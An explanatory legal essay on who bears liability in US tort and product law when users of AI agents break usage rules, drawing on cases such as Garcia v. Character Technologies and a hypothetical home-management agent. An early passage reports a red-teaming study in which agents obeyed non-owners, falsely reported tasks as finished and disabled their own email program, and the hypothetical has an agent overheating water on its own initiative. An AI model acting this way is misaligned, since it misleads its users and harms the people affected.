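# Who answers for harm when users of AI agents break the usage rules

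## Usage rules, AI agents and the law of accidents

A company's usage rules set out what people may and may not do with its artificial-intelligence (AI) system and what they must check for themselves. When someone breaks a rule and harm follows, a court may have to decide whether the loss falls on the person who broke the rule, on the company that wrote it, or partly on each. American courts decide this mostly under tort law, the law on compensation for wrongful injury, and especially under its branch on defective products. The European Union has its own product-liability rules, which it has revised with AI in mind.

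The question is more pressing with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as paying a bill, sending a message or changing a setting, as well as answer questions. A chatbot's bad answer usually does damage only after a person acts on it, but an agent can do damage directly. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents their own email accounts, file storage and nearly unrestricted use of a computer, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The agents carried out instructions from people who were not their owners, and in several cases they reported a task as finished when it was not. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so in a dispute over a secret it disabled its email program without reliably checking that the secret was gone. Because the researchers were looking for failures, their results show that such failures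 occur, but not how often.

### Where the rules appear

A user rarely finds all the rules in one document. Terms of use are the general contract with the company. A usage policy lists forbidden and restricted uses. Setup instructions and on-screen warnings reach people when they install or operate the system. In *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), OpenAI told users of its agent that they had already agreed to three separate documents, then added further guidance. Help pages also contain rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives examples of forbidden agent uses on its help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, including unauthorized or fraudulent payments.

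Anthropic and OpenAI make users responsible for their agents. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, users "are responsible for ensuring that agents they build or deploy" comply with the policy, including in what the agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives such documents. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users of dots, the company's personal agents, are responsible for what the agents do on their behalf. They must set appropriate limits, supervise the agents in proportion to the risk, and monitor their accounts, since they are also responsible for the agents' purchases. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also ban automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as medicine, housing and financial activities.

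The usual penalty for breaking these rules is loss of access. Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their service, or close their accounts, and OpenAI reserves similar powers. These measures do not compensate anyone who is harmed, and a clause that makes the user "responsible" cannot by itself settle what the company owes someone who never accepted it.

### Developer, deployer and user

Several parties are usually behind an agent's action. The developer is the company that builds the AI model. The deployer is the company that offers an AI system to users under its own name. The user is the person who operates the system and has accepted its usage rules. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with dots. A third party is someone harmed who is not the user and has not agreed to any rules.

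Writers and companies use different terms for the parties involved, which causes confusion when their texts are read together. Anthropic counts businesses that build on its models among its "users". Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, uses "deployer" for anyone who relies on an agent, so a driver who chooses an autonomous car is its deployer. Shapira and colleagues refer to an agent's "owner" and the "provider" of its model.

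Developers also set rules for deployers, who can break them too. Anthropic has requirements for systems in which a Claude model controls equipment that can injure people, such as heating elements, and no person approves the commands. The equipment itself, or a controller that works independently of the model, must enforce limits such as a maximum temperature, and a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it. Anthropic exempts household devices that stay within the manufacturer's built-in safety limits if the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience.

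In a hypothetical case, a company (the deployer) sells households an agent that manages the home and runs on a model built by another company (the developer). The deployer's rules require the homeowner, who is the user, to approve every change to the water heater and every payment to a new payee. The owner switches on automatic approval, so the agent's requests go through without anyone looking at them. The agent raises the water temperature, and the water scalds a guest. On another day, the agent receives a forged invoice from a new payee and pays it with the owner's money.

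### The vocabulary of accident law

A tort is an act or failure to act that causes a kind of harm for which courts give a remedy. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges made much of it case by case, so the details vary by state.

Negligence is carelessness that causes harm. The standard example in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of the US Congress, is a motorist who looks at a phone instead of the road and kills someone. The injured person, or the family, must prove four things: that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that a recognized injury followed, and that the breach caused the injury. Courts have been more reluctant to hear negligence claims over purely financial losses, such as lost revenue, than over physical injury and property damage. Both users and companies can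 be negligent. Herbosch identifies software developers' two main duties as making the software reliable and giving users adequate instructions for using it reliably.

Under strict product liability, an injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A customer hurt when a soft-drink bottle bursts need only prove that a commercial seller sold the bottle, that it was already defective when it was sold, and that the defect caused the injury. One reason courts have given is that a business can often bear or insure against such a loss more easily than the injured person can. The classic statement of the rule was published in 1965 by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars. Courts often follow its "Restatements" of the law. The Institute made sellers liable even if they had "exercised all possible care" and even if the injured user had no contract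 with them, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a free law-school casebook. Most states adopted the rule. Whether an AI agent counts as a product is disputed, though Herbosch thinks courts will probably treat it as one.

In 1998 the Institute sorted product defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, such as one badly made bolt among thousands of good ones. A design defect is a flaw in the plan itself, so every copy has it. The third kind is inadequate instructions or warnings.

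Whether a flaw counts as a manufacturing defect or a design defect can decide a case. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which CALI reprints, a driver blamed a pickup truck's rear axle assembly for a crash, and a jury awarded him $215,380. The Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not required the jury to find that the truck departed from Ford's specifications. Without that finding, the court reasoned, the jurors might have been faulting the design, and a design claim in Texas requires proof that a safer alternative existed. For AI agents, the distinction is fairly easy to apply in at least one respect, because a setting that ships with every copy is part of the design.

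Justia's lay guide, *Design Defects Supporting Products Liability Legal Claims*, illustrates a design defect with a power tool whose plastic guard has openings wide enough for a hand to slip through. Under the Institute's 1998 definition, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The "reasonable alternative design" requirement has been controversial because it seems to make the injured person show how the maker should have built the product. States differ on whether to demand this.

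A product can be defective for failure to warn, as when hair dye is sold without a warning about a known allergic reaction. Even a dye that could not be made any better can be defective in this way, because a buyer who knew of the risk could have avoided it. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction on such claims, the danger must be one that ordinary consumers would not have recognized, and the missing warning must have been a substantial factor in causing the harm. A warning does not excuse a maker from adopting a reasonable safer design.

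Misuse is use that the maker did not intend. Standing on a kitchen chair to change a light bulb is misuse that every chair maker knows about, while propping up a car with the chair is misuse that few would expect. The difference matters because the California instruction covers dangers that arise when people use or misuse a product "in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way". Popper and Adler go further in *The Misuse of Product Misuse*, arguing that if a use is reasonably foreseeable, a maker should never avoid liability on the ground that it did not intend that use.

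Causation has two parts. Suppose a shopkeeper leaves a spill on the floor, and a customer slips and breaks a wrist. The spill is an actual cause of the injury because the customer would not have fallen without it. It is also what lawyers call a proximate cause, because a broken wrist is the kind of harm to expect from a wet floor. Now suppose the customer's ambulance blocks the street, and a passing salesman misses a meeting and loses a contract. The spill is an actual cause of his loss too, but the connection is too remote for the shopkeeper to owe him anything.

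### Who gets hurt, and by what kind of user

With these terms in hand, rule-breaking by users divides into three situations, and a company's defenses differ in each.

Sometimes the user who broke the rule is also the one harmed, like the owner who loses money to the forged invoice. The company can argue that the owner was given the rule and ignored it, and OpenAI has argued in court that a user who came to harm had broken its terms. But breaking a rule does not automatically end the claim. In California, misuse defeats a strict-liability claim entirely only if it was unforeseeable and was the sole cause of the injury. Otherwise, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability*, a jury may weigh it as part of comparative fault, dividing damages according to each party's share of the blame. If the jury puts 40 percent of the fault for a $10,000 loss on the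 user and the rest on the company, the user recovers $6,000.

The scalded guest was hurt because a careless user broke a rule that the guest never saw and had no chance to follow. The guest can bring a negligence claim against the owner and can also try to show that the agent was defective. The company cannot argue that the guest broke a promise, but it can still blame the owner, since the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability* lets juries assign part of the fault to a third person. Herbosch treats the difference between people who chose to rely on an agent and people who did not as fundamental. Outsiders generally cannot change their behavior to avoid the harm, so leaving them with the loss gives nobody a reason to be more careful. Herbosch would therefore give them a claim against both the developer and whoever chose to rely on the agent. That is a proposal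 about what the law should aim at, and American courts do not all divide damages in a way that would achieve it.

In the remaining case, the user means harm. If the owner in the example turns off the approvals so that the agent will burn the guest, the owner has probably committed battery, an intentional tort, and is more likely to face punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish. Much of what Anthropic and OpenAI forbid in their usage policies, such as fraud, weapons and harassment, is similarly deliberate. A company sued by the guest will argue that the owner's act was a superseding cause, a later act so independent or unusual that it ends the responsibility of anyone who acted earlier. That argument is more likely to succeed here than when the owner only wanted fewer prompts.

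The forger of the invoice also meant harm, but was not a user of the agent and had not accepted its usage rules. The only person who broke the rules was the owner, who lost the money.

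## Which claims can be brought, and against whom

A company sued over an injury usually asks the judge to dismiss the case before a jury hears it. In ruling on this motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's version of the facts is true and decides only whether the law would then give a remedy. Many of the rulings on AI systems so far come from this stage, so they show which claims can go forward but not which will win. The user's rule-breaking matters little at this point, when the judge first has to settle what kind of thing the AI system is.

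### Product or service

Strict liability covers products. An audit is a service, so a client harmed by a careless audit normally has to prove negligence. The American Law Institute's 1998 definition of a product covers tangible goods and other things, such as electricity, that people distribute and use in much the same way. Software does not fit this definition neatly. McWaters and Stubblefield write in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (2026) that for decades the law treated software as a service and left most disputes about it to contract law.

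Courts have also refused to treat ideas and information as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product claim by people who fell ill after using a guidebook to pick and eat wild mushrooms. The court reasoned that the book's paper was a product but the advice printed on it was not. A California court had reached a different result in 1985 over a printed aviation chart that omitted the highest ground near an airport. Pilots rely on charts much as they rely on instruments, and an agent that sets a water heater looks more like the chart than the guidebook.

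The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, spent months talking to chatbot characters on the app Character.AI, and killed himself in 2024 moments after a last exchange with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service, but Judge Anne Conway held that it was a product for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." The product claims therefore covered the missing age checks, the lack of a reporting tool and the human mannerisms that the company had programmed into the characters, but not the characters' remarks about sex and suicide.

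Conway took the distinction partly from a 2022 Florida case, *Brookes v. Lyft*, in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the design of the ride-hailing app for distracting the driver. The trial judge treated the app as a product. Like the scalded guest, the victim was not using the software.

The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case before a jury or an appeals court ruled on it. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants had also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that were not immediately available. Conway's order remains a trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations, and other courts may follow or ignore it.

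In Los Angeles, Judge Carolyn Kuhl took the opposite view in October 2023, ruling that social media platforms were not products. She oversees coordinated lawsuits by young people and their parents, who blame the design of Instagram, YouTube and similar platforms for addiction, depression and other harm. Everyone knows what a lawn mower is for, so a jury can judge whether it does the job safely. But a grandmother, a business and a teenager want different things from a social network, and its algorithms respond differently to each of them. Kuhl thought negligence law, which looks at how the companies behaved, was better suited to the cases, and she let the negligence claims proceed. That same year, a federal judge in northern California handling similar suits compared particular features of the platforms to tangible goods and allowed product liability claims.

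The first of the Los Angeles cases to reach a verdict shows that a plaintiff can win even if the platform is not classed as a product. On March 25, 2026, a jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent toward a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70 percent of it from Meta, and found that the companies had acted with malice, according to KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026). Punitive damages brought the total to $6 million. Both companies have appealed, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported in July.

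Under Kuhl's reasoning, the company has a credible argument, because the home-management agent also adapts to its user and does many jobs. That argument is weaker against a claim about the automatic-approval setting, which works the same way in every household. A careful lawyer for the guest would plead both strict liability and negligence. The negligence claim would survive a ruling that the agent is a service, but the guest would then have to prove that the company acted unreasonably.

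California courts already let such negligence claims proceed against companies whose customers leave company equipment in dangerous places. In *Hacala v. Bird Rides* (2023), a woman tripped over a rental scooter sticking out into a sidewalk. An appeals court let her sue the rental company, which could track its scooters and had accepted a city permit requiring it to deal with badly parked ones.

Whether software counts as a product is unresolved in a group of coordinated lawsuits about ChatGPT in California. The European Union has settled the question by including software in its definition of a product.

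### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can sue the user but generally not the network. An AI agent composes its own messages and commands, which suggests that its maker is answering for its own product rather than for other people's words. But the agent also works from material that users and websites supply, so the company could argue that Section 230 protects it. Neither Judge Conway nor Judge Kuhl decided whether a model's output counts as someone else's information. The defendants in *Garcia* relied mainly on free speech.

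Kuhl decided that Section 230 does not protect a platform from claims about its own design. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *P.F. v. Meta Platforms* (2025), Meta argued that "infinite scroll", which keeps loading new posts, had merely led K.G.M. to other people's content. Kuhl refused to end the case on that ground because there was evidence that the feature itself had harmed K.G.M., and the jury had to decide whether the feature or the content was to blame. After the verdict she rejected the argument again, noting that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). The appeals will test this reasoning.

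The same approach would help the owner whose agent paid the forged invoice. The forger wrote the invoice, but the owner's complaint is that the agent paid it without a confirmation step, which requires a person's approval before the agent acts. A company can add that step without checking or removing anyone's speech.

On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, also made Section 230 less useful to defendants. It held that the law is a defense against liability, not protection from being sued, so defendants who lose the argument early will generally have to go through the rest of the case before they can appeal. On Techdirt's *section 230* page, the technology writer Mike Masnick objected that the law's chief benefit had been to get baseless cases thrown out at the start.

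The constitutional defense rests on the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, including through damages awards. Conway accepted that Character.AI's maker could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the chatbot to video games and social media, which the amendment protects, without explaining why words assembled by a language model are expressive in the same way. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which US Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett distinguished between an algorithm that carries out its owner's choice to exclude a message and an AI tool that the owner lets make that choice.

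Conway's refusal left open whether chatbot output is protected speech, although both sides have described it as going further. Garcia's lawyers, in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), announced that the outputs "are not protected speech". AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), which criticizes the decision, treated it as a sign that the output might not be protected and called that unfortunate. OpenAI faces the same dispute in a suit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

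The free-speech defense should be weaker when an agent acts rather than only producing text. Raising the temperature of a water heater expresses nothing, and neither does a bank transfer in any ordinary sense. Even harm done through words is not always exempt from liability. In 1975 the California Supreme Court rejected a free-speech defense by a radio station whose contest led listeners to race through city streets, causing a fatal crash.

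### When the only loss is money

Under the economic loss rule, a person who has lost only money, without bodily injury or damage to property other than the defective product itself, usually cannot recover in tort. The US Supreme Court gave the standard explanation in 1986, in a case about ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. Buyers can protect themselves against a disappointing product through the price, a warranty or insurance, and contract law exists to enforce such bargains. Judges also fear unlimited claims, because one mistake can cost many people unpredictable amounts of money.

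The guest's claim easily passes this test. A burn is a bodily injury, and the guest can also recover the medical bills and lost wages that result from it. If the hot water had also ruined a neighbor's ceiling, the neighbor could recover for that damage.

A claim over the forged invoice is harder because the owner lost only money. The owner could argue that the money was "other property" that a defective agent allowed a thief to take, but courts have been reluctant to accept such arguments. In 2018 a federal appeals court applied the economic loss rule against banks that had covered fraudulent charges after hackers stole card data from Schnucks, a supermarket chain, even though the banks had no direct contract with Schnucks. The same year, a federal judge in California dismissed Colorado drivers' product-liability claims over Ford's dashboard software under Colorado's version of the rule.

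States differ in the exceptions they allow, but fraud is usually one. Another covers relationships in which one side depends on the other's professional care, as a client depends on an accountant. That exception might apply to a company that sells an agent to manage a household's bills, but probably not to an ordinary software subscription. Consumer-protection statutes are another basis for suing. In *Garcia*, a claim under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices survived the motion to dismiss. If the deployer had advertised that its agent never pays a stranger without asking, the owner could sue over the advertisement or enforce it as a promise.

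An outsider who loses only money may have no claim at all. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost trade. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019 because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. If an agent floods a small shop with false orders, the shopkeeper could be in a similar position.

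The economic loss rule matters more for agents than for most products. A faulty agent with access to email and a bank account is more likely to misdirect a payment, cancel a booking or buy the wrong thing than to injure someone, and tort law is weakest for those errors. The rule also leaves the owner to rely on a contract that the company wrote.

### What the terms of use can do

Courts generally enforce online terms when the user had reasonable notice of them and did something that showed agreement, such as clicking a button beside a clear link. This holds even if the user never read the terms. Courts often refuse to enforce terms that a company puts behind a faint link at the foot of a page, because a visitor could use the service without noticing them.

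A liability cap limits what the company must pay, often to the fees the user has paid over some period. If the owner pays $20 a month and the cap equals one year's fees, the owner can recover at most $240 of a $10,000 loss on a forged invoice. Such caps often hold for financial losses, though a court can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair term, and California does not let companies contract out of liability for their own fraud or willful injury. Caps are much less likely to hold for bodily injury. The sales law that nearly every state has adopted presumes that a cap on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unfair, and product-liability law generally does not let a seller disclaim responsibility for injuring people. If the owner had been scalded, the cap would probably not stop a product claim, although the company could still point to the ignored instruction.

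An arbitration clause sends the dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a judge and jury, and often prevents users from suing as a group. Few people will bother to arbitrate alone over a loss of a few hundred dollars. A 1925 federal law requires courts to enforce most of these clauses, and a broadly worded one can cover injury claims too. The owner may therefore have a sound claim that no court ever hears.

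None of this binds the guest, because a contract governs the people who agreed to it. The guest's claim rests instead on duties that tort law imposes to protect everyone. In the *Garcia* order, Conway noted that Florida has extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders since 1976. An outsider who sues to enforce the contract's promises, however, may have to accept its arbitration clause, and states disagree about whether a user's agreement to arbitrate binds relatives who sue over the user's death. A family member who operates the agent through the owner's account could also face an argument about consent, unlike a dinner guest who only turned on a tap.

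The clause that makes the owner "responsible" may still affect who pays in the end. Some terms require the user to reimburse the company for claims by outsiders. The guest could sue and collect from the company, which could then try to recover the money from the owner, though a court might not enforce such a term against a consumer.

Defendants may also point to unread terms when they are sued for failing to warn. Meta pointed out that K.G.M. had not read Instagram's terms of service before opening her accounts, and argued that further warnings would have changed nothing. The Los Angeles Superior Court left the matter to the jury because she complained that Meta had given no prominent warning, not that it should have added one to the terms.

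### Choosing the defendant

The guest can sue the owner, the deployer and the developer in one case. The deployer is usually the easiest company to hold liable because it sold the agent to the household, and product law generally treats a business that sells another firm's product under its own name as the manufacturer.

The developer supplied the model, which is one part of the agent. *Garcia* is the most useful ruling here because of how Conway treated Google, which had not released the app. She applied Florida's rule for makers of component parts, under which a plaintiff can claim either that the part itself was defective and caused the harm, or that its maker took a substantial role in building it into the finished product and so made the product defective. Conway wrote that Google would not count as the supplier of a part merely because Character.AI used technology similar to that underlying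 LaMDA, an earlier Google language model. Google had made that technology public, though not the model itself. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and had supplied computing power without which the app could not exist, and these allegations, if true, were enough to make Google the supplier of a part. Conway postponed the question of whether a Florida court had power over the founders, so their position was less settled than Garcia's lawyers suggested.

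By this reasoning, a developer that sells general access to a model has a better defense than one whose engineers help a deployer decide when the home agent may act without approval. A guest might still argue that the model itself was defective, for example because it issued a dangerous temperature command without any check.

Changes made to the product after it leaves the seller complicate the claim. Under the classic rule of 1965, a seller is strictly liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. Suppose the developer's model paused before risky actions and the deployer trained it not to. The developer would say that the deployer had created the defect, and the guest would have to show that the developer could have expected the change or that the model was unsafe before it. The owner's switch to automatic approval does not alter the product in the way that removing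 a bolted-on guard would, because the deployer built that setting.

Companies may also argue that the user, not the company, acts through an agent. The Ninth Circuit gave that argument some support on August 4, 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon's site for its users. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and won an order barring the assistant from its store. The appeals court set the order aside, reasoning that the assistant was a tool rather than a person and that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on how that law applies to AI agents.

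This decision would do little to help a company sued by the scalded guest. The judges were interpreting a statute that carries prison terms, and they gave weight to the principle that courts should read unclear criminal laws narrowly. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that they also declined to say whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims". Besides, product liability does not depend on who performed the act. For example, the maker of a power saw can be liable for a missing guard even though the customer operates the saw.

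In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman read the decision as an invitation to examine exactly what a provider does to help its users' agents. A provider that helps enough could become the legally responsible actor, though nobody yet knows how much help is enough. Masnick made a similar point on Techdirt's *negligence* page, writing that a person does the accessing but it is hard to say which one.

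The ruling also has a downside for users, because if the user is the one who enters the website, the user may also be the one who breaks its rules. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its customers accept. A user who sends an agent shopping may therefore be bound by two sets of usage rules, the deployer's and the store's.

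## Whether the rule-breaking was foreseeable

A company that cannot get a case dismissed will usually argue next that it had no reason to expect the user's behavior. In negligence, people need not guard against dangers that a reasonable person would not have anticipated, and in product liability, makers need not design against unforeseeable risks. The deployer of the home-management agent will therefore point out that it told owners to approve every change to the water heater, and will say it could not have known that this owner would switch on automatic approval. The strength of that argument depends partly on what judges mean by "foreseeable" and partly on evidence about how people treat rules and approval requests.

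### From intended use to expected use

Early English law held wrongdoers liable for the direct results of their acts whether or not anyone could have predicted them, according to Abungu's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), an article on how American negligence law should treat AI agents. In the nineteenth century, as railways and factories produced new kinds of accident, judges began to ask what a reasonable person would have anticipated. This question could limit liability or extend it. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court used it to extend liability, holding that a carmaker owed care even to people who had not bought the car from it, because a badly made car would foreseeably injure them.

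Manufacturers could still argue that a product only had to be safe for its intended use, but car crash cases weakened that argument. In 1966 a federal appeals court held in *Evans v. General Motors* that a carmaker did not have to design for collisions. The court reasoned that crashing is not a car's intended use, even if the maker knows that some buyers will crash. Two years later another federal appeals court rejected this view in *Larsen v. General Motors*, because crashes are a normal and expected result of putting cars on the road. Most courts followed *Larsen*, and the court that decided *Evans* abandoned its rule in 1977.

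Most American courts now require a maker to account for the uses it intended and any other use, including misuse, that a reasonable maker in its position would have expected. A use can be foreseeable even if it is rare, the maker did not expect it, or the maker prohibited it. Courts consider how severe an injury would be as well as how likely it is, so a rare mistake that burns people may call for more precaution than a frequent one that wastes hot water.

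### A child and a lighter meant for adults

In the Texas Supreme Court case *Hernandez Ex Rel. Emeterio v. Tokai Corp* (1999), the user was a child who was never supposed to have the product. Rita Emeterio bought disposable lighters for her bar, and her daughter, Gloria Hernandez, took some for herself. In April 1995, Hernandez's five-year-old daughter found a lighter in her mother's purse, on the top shelf of a closet, and started a fire that severely burned her two-year-old brother.

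Hernandez sued Tokai, the manufacturer, on the boy's behalf, arguing that the lighter should have had a child-resistant mechanism. Tokai did not dispute that such mechanisms existed and cost almost nothing to add. It argued that it sold the lighter to adults, had warned them to keep it from children, and had no duty to protect children from a danger every adult understands. A federal judge ruled for Tokai without a trial.

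The case depended on Texas law, so the federal appeals court sent the Texas Supreme Court a certified question, which is a request to say what the state's law is. It asked whether a child injured by another child's misuse of a product could bring a design-defect claim if the maker intended the product only for adults, the danger was obvious to the maker and to those adults, and a safer design was available.

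The Texas court answered that none of these facts ruled out the claim, but that even together they were not enough to win it. A maker has to design only against foreseeable risks, but those can include risks that arise from misuse. The jury should consider the misuse when it divides responsibility for the injury. The fact that the danger was obvious weighed against the claim and might decide a particular case, but it did not automatically bar the claim. The injured boy could sue although he had never touched the lighter, because Texas already let bystanders recover. The court also refused to exempt simple tools such as hammers and knives.

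A plaintiff in Texas must prove both that a safer design existed and that the product was unreasonably dangerous. The court judged the lighter's usefulness by what it did for adults. A product for adults does not have to be childproof just because a child might get hold of it. Likewise, experienced carpenters may buy a nail gun that would be unsafe in a home workshop. Otherwise, the court wrote, the least capable user would hold everyone else "hostage to the lowest common denominator." It left the federal courts to decide whether Hernandez's case should go to a jury.

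The court had to weigh the chance that adults would let a child get hold of a lighter, and the harm that would follow. Everyone agreed that a lighter is dangerous in a child's hands. The record suggested that some children would almost certainly get hold of lighters, that this would be rare compared with the number sold, and that the harm could be extreme.

For the home agent, the corresponding risk is that owners will stop looking at approval requests. The deployer is in a weaker position than Tokai on this point, because its intended customer misused the agent through a setting the deployer had built. The deployer's best answer is that the court respects consumer choice. Some adults prefer a lighter without a child-resistant mechanism, and some homeowners would rather not receive a request each time the agent adjusts the heating. But a deployer who makes this argument is defending the design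 as reasonable and concedes that the behavior was foreseeable. The same court had already upheld a verdict for a mechanic who ignored a clear warning, in *Uniroyal v. Martinez* (1998).

### How much the company must have foreseen

Suppose an owner ignored an instruction, and the agent later read an article about bacteria in hot-water tanks and raised the temperature to kill them on a weekend when the owner had a guest, who was hurt. The guest's lawyer will say that an owner ignored an instruction and somebody got hurt, which anyone could have predicted. The company's lawyer will describe the whole sequence of events and argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Both descriptions are accurate, but an event becomes less foreseeable as its description gets more detailed, and no rule of logic fixes the right amount of detail.

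Foreseeability comes up at three points in a negligence case. The judge considers it when deciding whether there was a duty of care, and the jury considers it when deciding breach and again when deciding proximate cause.

States differ most over how foreseeability bears on duty. Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider it when deciding duty, because they see it as a question of fact for the jury. Most states still do. Abungu relies on a 2011 survey by the law professor Jonathan Cardi, who found that most courts look closely at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk, and only a handful consistently ask about a general category of harm. A judge who requires the particular harm to have been foreseeable can end a case before a jury hears it.

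The test for breach is more forgiving. Cardi imagines two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car. They were equally careless because they created the same range of dangers, although the second will owe far more in damages. For proximate cause, the jury considers the specific injury, but many courts require only that it be of the same general kind as the danger the defendant created. In one old railroad case, a collision sent an engine around a circular track until it struck a passenger train, and the court still treated a passenger's injury as foreseeable.

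Abungu proposes changing only the first of these decisions. At the duty stage, judges would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it resulted from an autonomous agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behavior that conflicts with what people intended). The injured person would not have to show that the developer could have predicted the particular chain of events. Nothing would change in states such as Oregon, where courts already presume foreseeability in effect. Courts in states such as Iowa and Nebraska, which presume a duty but let policy reasons defeat it, would accept only extraordinary reasons, such as national security. The biggest change would come in states such as New York, where judges examine the circumstances of each case.

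Developers often say that nobody can predict exactly what a modern AI model will do. The proposal rests on Abungu's reply that developers chose to build such models, because these models perform better than simpler ones whose decisions people can trace, and should not escape liability through unpredictability they created. One objection is that any system capable enough to be useful is unpredictable. Fixed rules could run a water heater, but they could not also read invoices and answer a homeowner's questions. Even so, the developer chose to sell the more capable system, and a deployer chose to connect it to something that can burn people. Those choices seem enough to support a duty to take care, though they do not show that either company breached that duty.

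Abungu's rule would make a difference to the scalded guest's case in a New York court. Without it, the developer could argue at the outset that it could not have anticipated an agent reading about bacteria and overheating a tank, and it might win without a trial. Under the rule, the judge would ask only whether the guest suffered a personal injury through the misuse or malfunction of an agent, which the guest plainly did. The jury would then consider how likely owners were to approve changes without looking at them, how badly hot water can burn, and what precautions the developer could have taken. On proximate cause, a burn is the kind of injury that makes a wrongly set water heater dangerous, whatever made the agent set it that way. A guest who fled the hot shower and was hit by a cyclist in the street would find proximate cause much harder to prove.

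The jury can still hear that the chain of events was bizarre, so the dispute about detail moves to a stage where the guest can answer with evidence, such as the deployer's records of how often owners approve requests. The lawyer Dilan Esper and the law professor Gregory Keating have objected to dropping foreseeability from the duty question, arguing that a company cannot take precautions against something it cannot anticipate. Their objection is serious for strange malfunctions, but it has little force when the user has merely ignored an instruction. Abungu also replies that foreseeability would still count at the later stages.

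The proposal covers only negligence claims for personal injury, against developers, over agents that work with little or no supervision. The forged invoice falls outside it because the owner lost only money. The deployer falls outside it too, although the reasoning applies at least as well to a deployer, which writes the rules for owners and can see how they use the agent. In a design-defect claim, the court does not have to find a duty in the same way, but it must still choose how to describe the risk. In *Hernandez*, the Texas court described it fairly generally, asking whether adults would let children get at lighters rather than whether a five-year-old would reach a purse on a top shelf.

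Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts examine how an AI system makes predictions, as a stand-in for what the people behind it could have foreseen. If the home agent's records included an estimate that the new temperature could scald someone, a court using this method would count that against the companies. The idea is untested, and a court hardly needs it for ordinary rule-breaking.

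### The written prohibition as evidence

The deployer's instruction that the owner approve every change to the water heater helps both sides. The deployer can show that it told the owner what to do, which bears on whether its warning was adequate and how much of the blame belongs to the owner. The guest can show that the company had considered owners who do not check, since a company that has forbidden an act in writing has difficulty claiming that it did not foresee it. Tokai had the same difficulty because its warning about children and its argument that the danger was obvious both implied that it had foreseen the danger.

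For example, Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on the user's computer, by default asked for approval before it changed a file or ran a command. Users can turn these requests off. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic warned that skipping them could have destructive results and "should not be used outside of isolated environments", meaning machines with no access to anything valuable. Anthropic later reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that 25 percent of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

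Some of those sessions surely took place in isolated environments and broke no rule, so the figure is an upper limit on that kind of breach, not an estimate of it. It still shows that the company knew the forbidden option was in wide use. If an unsupervised session later destroyed a customer's data, it would be very hard to argue, given the warning and the measurement, that nobody could have expected it.

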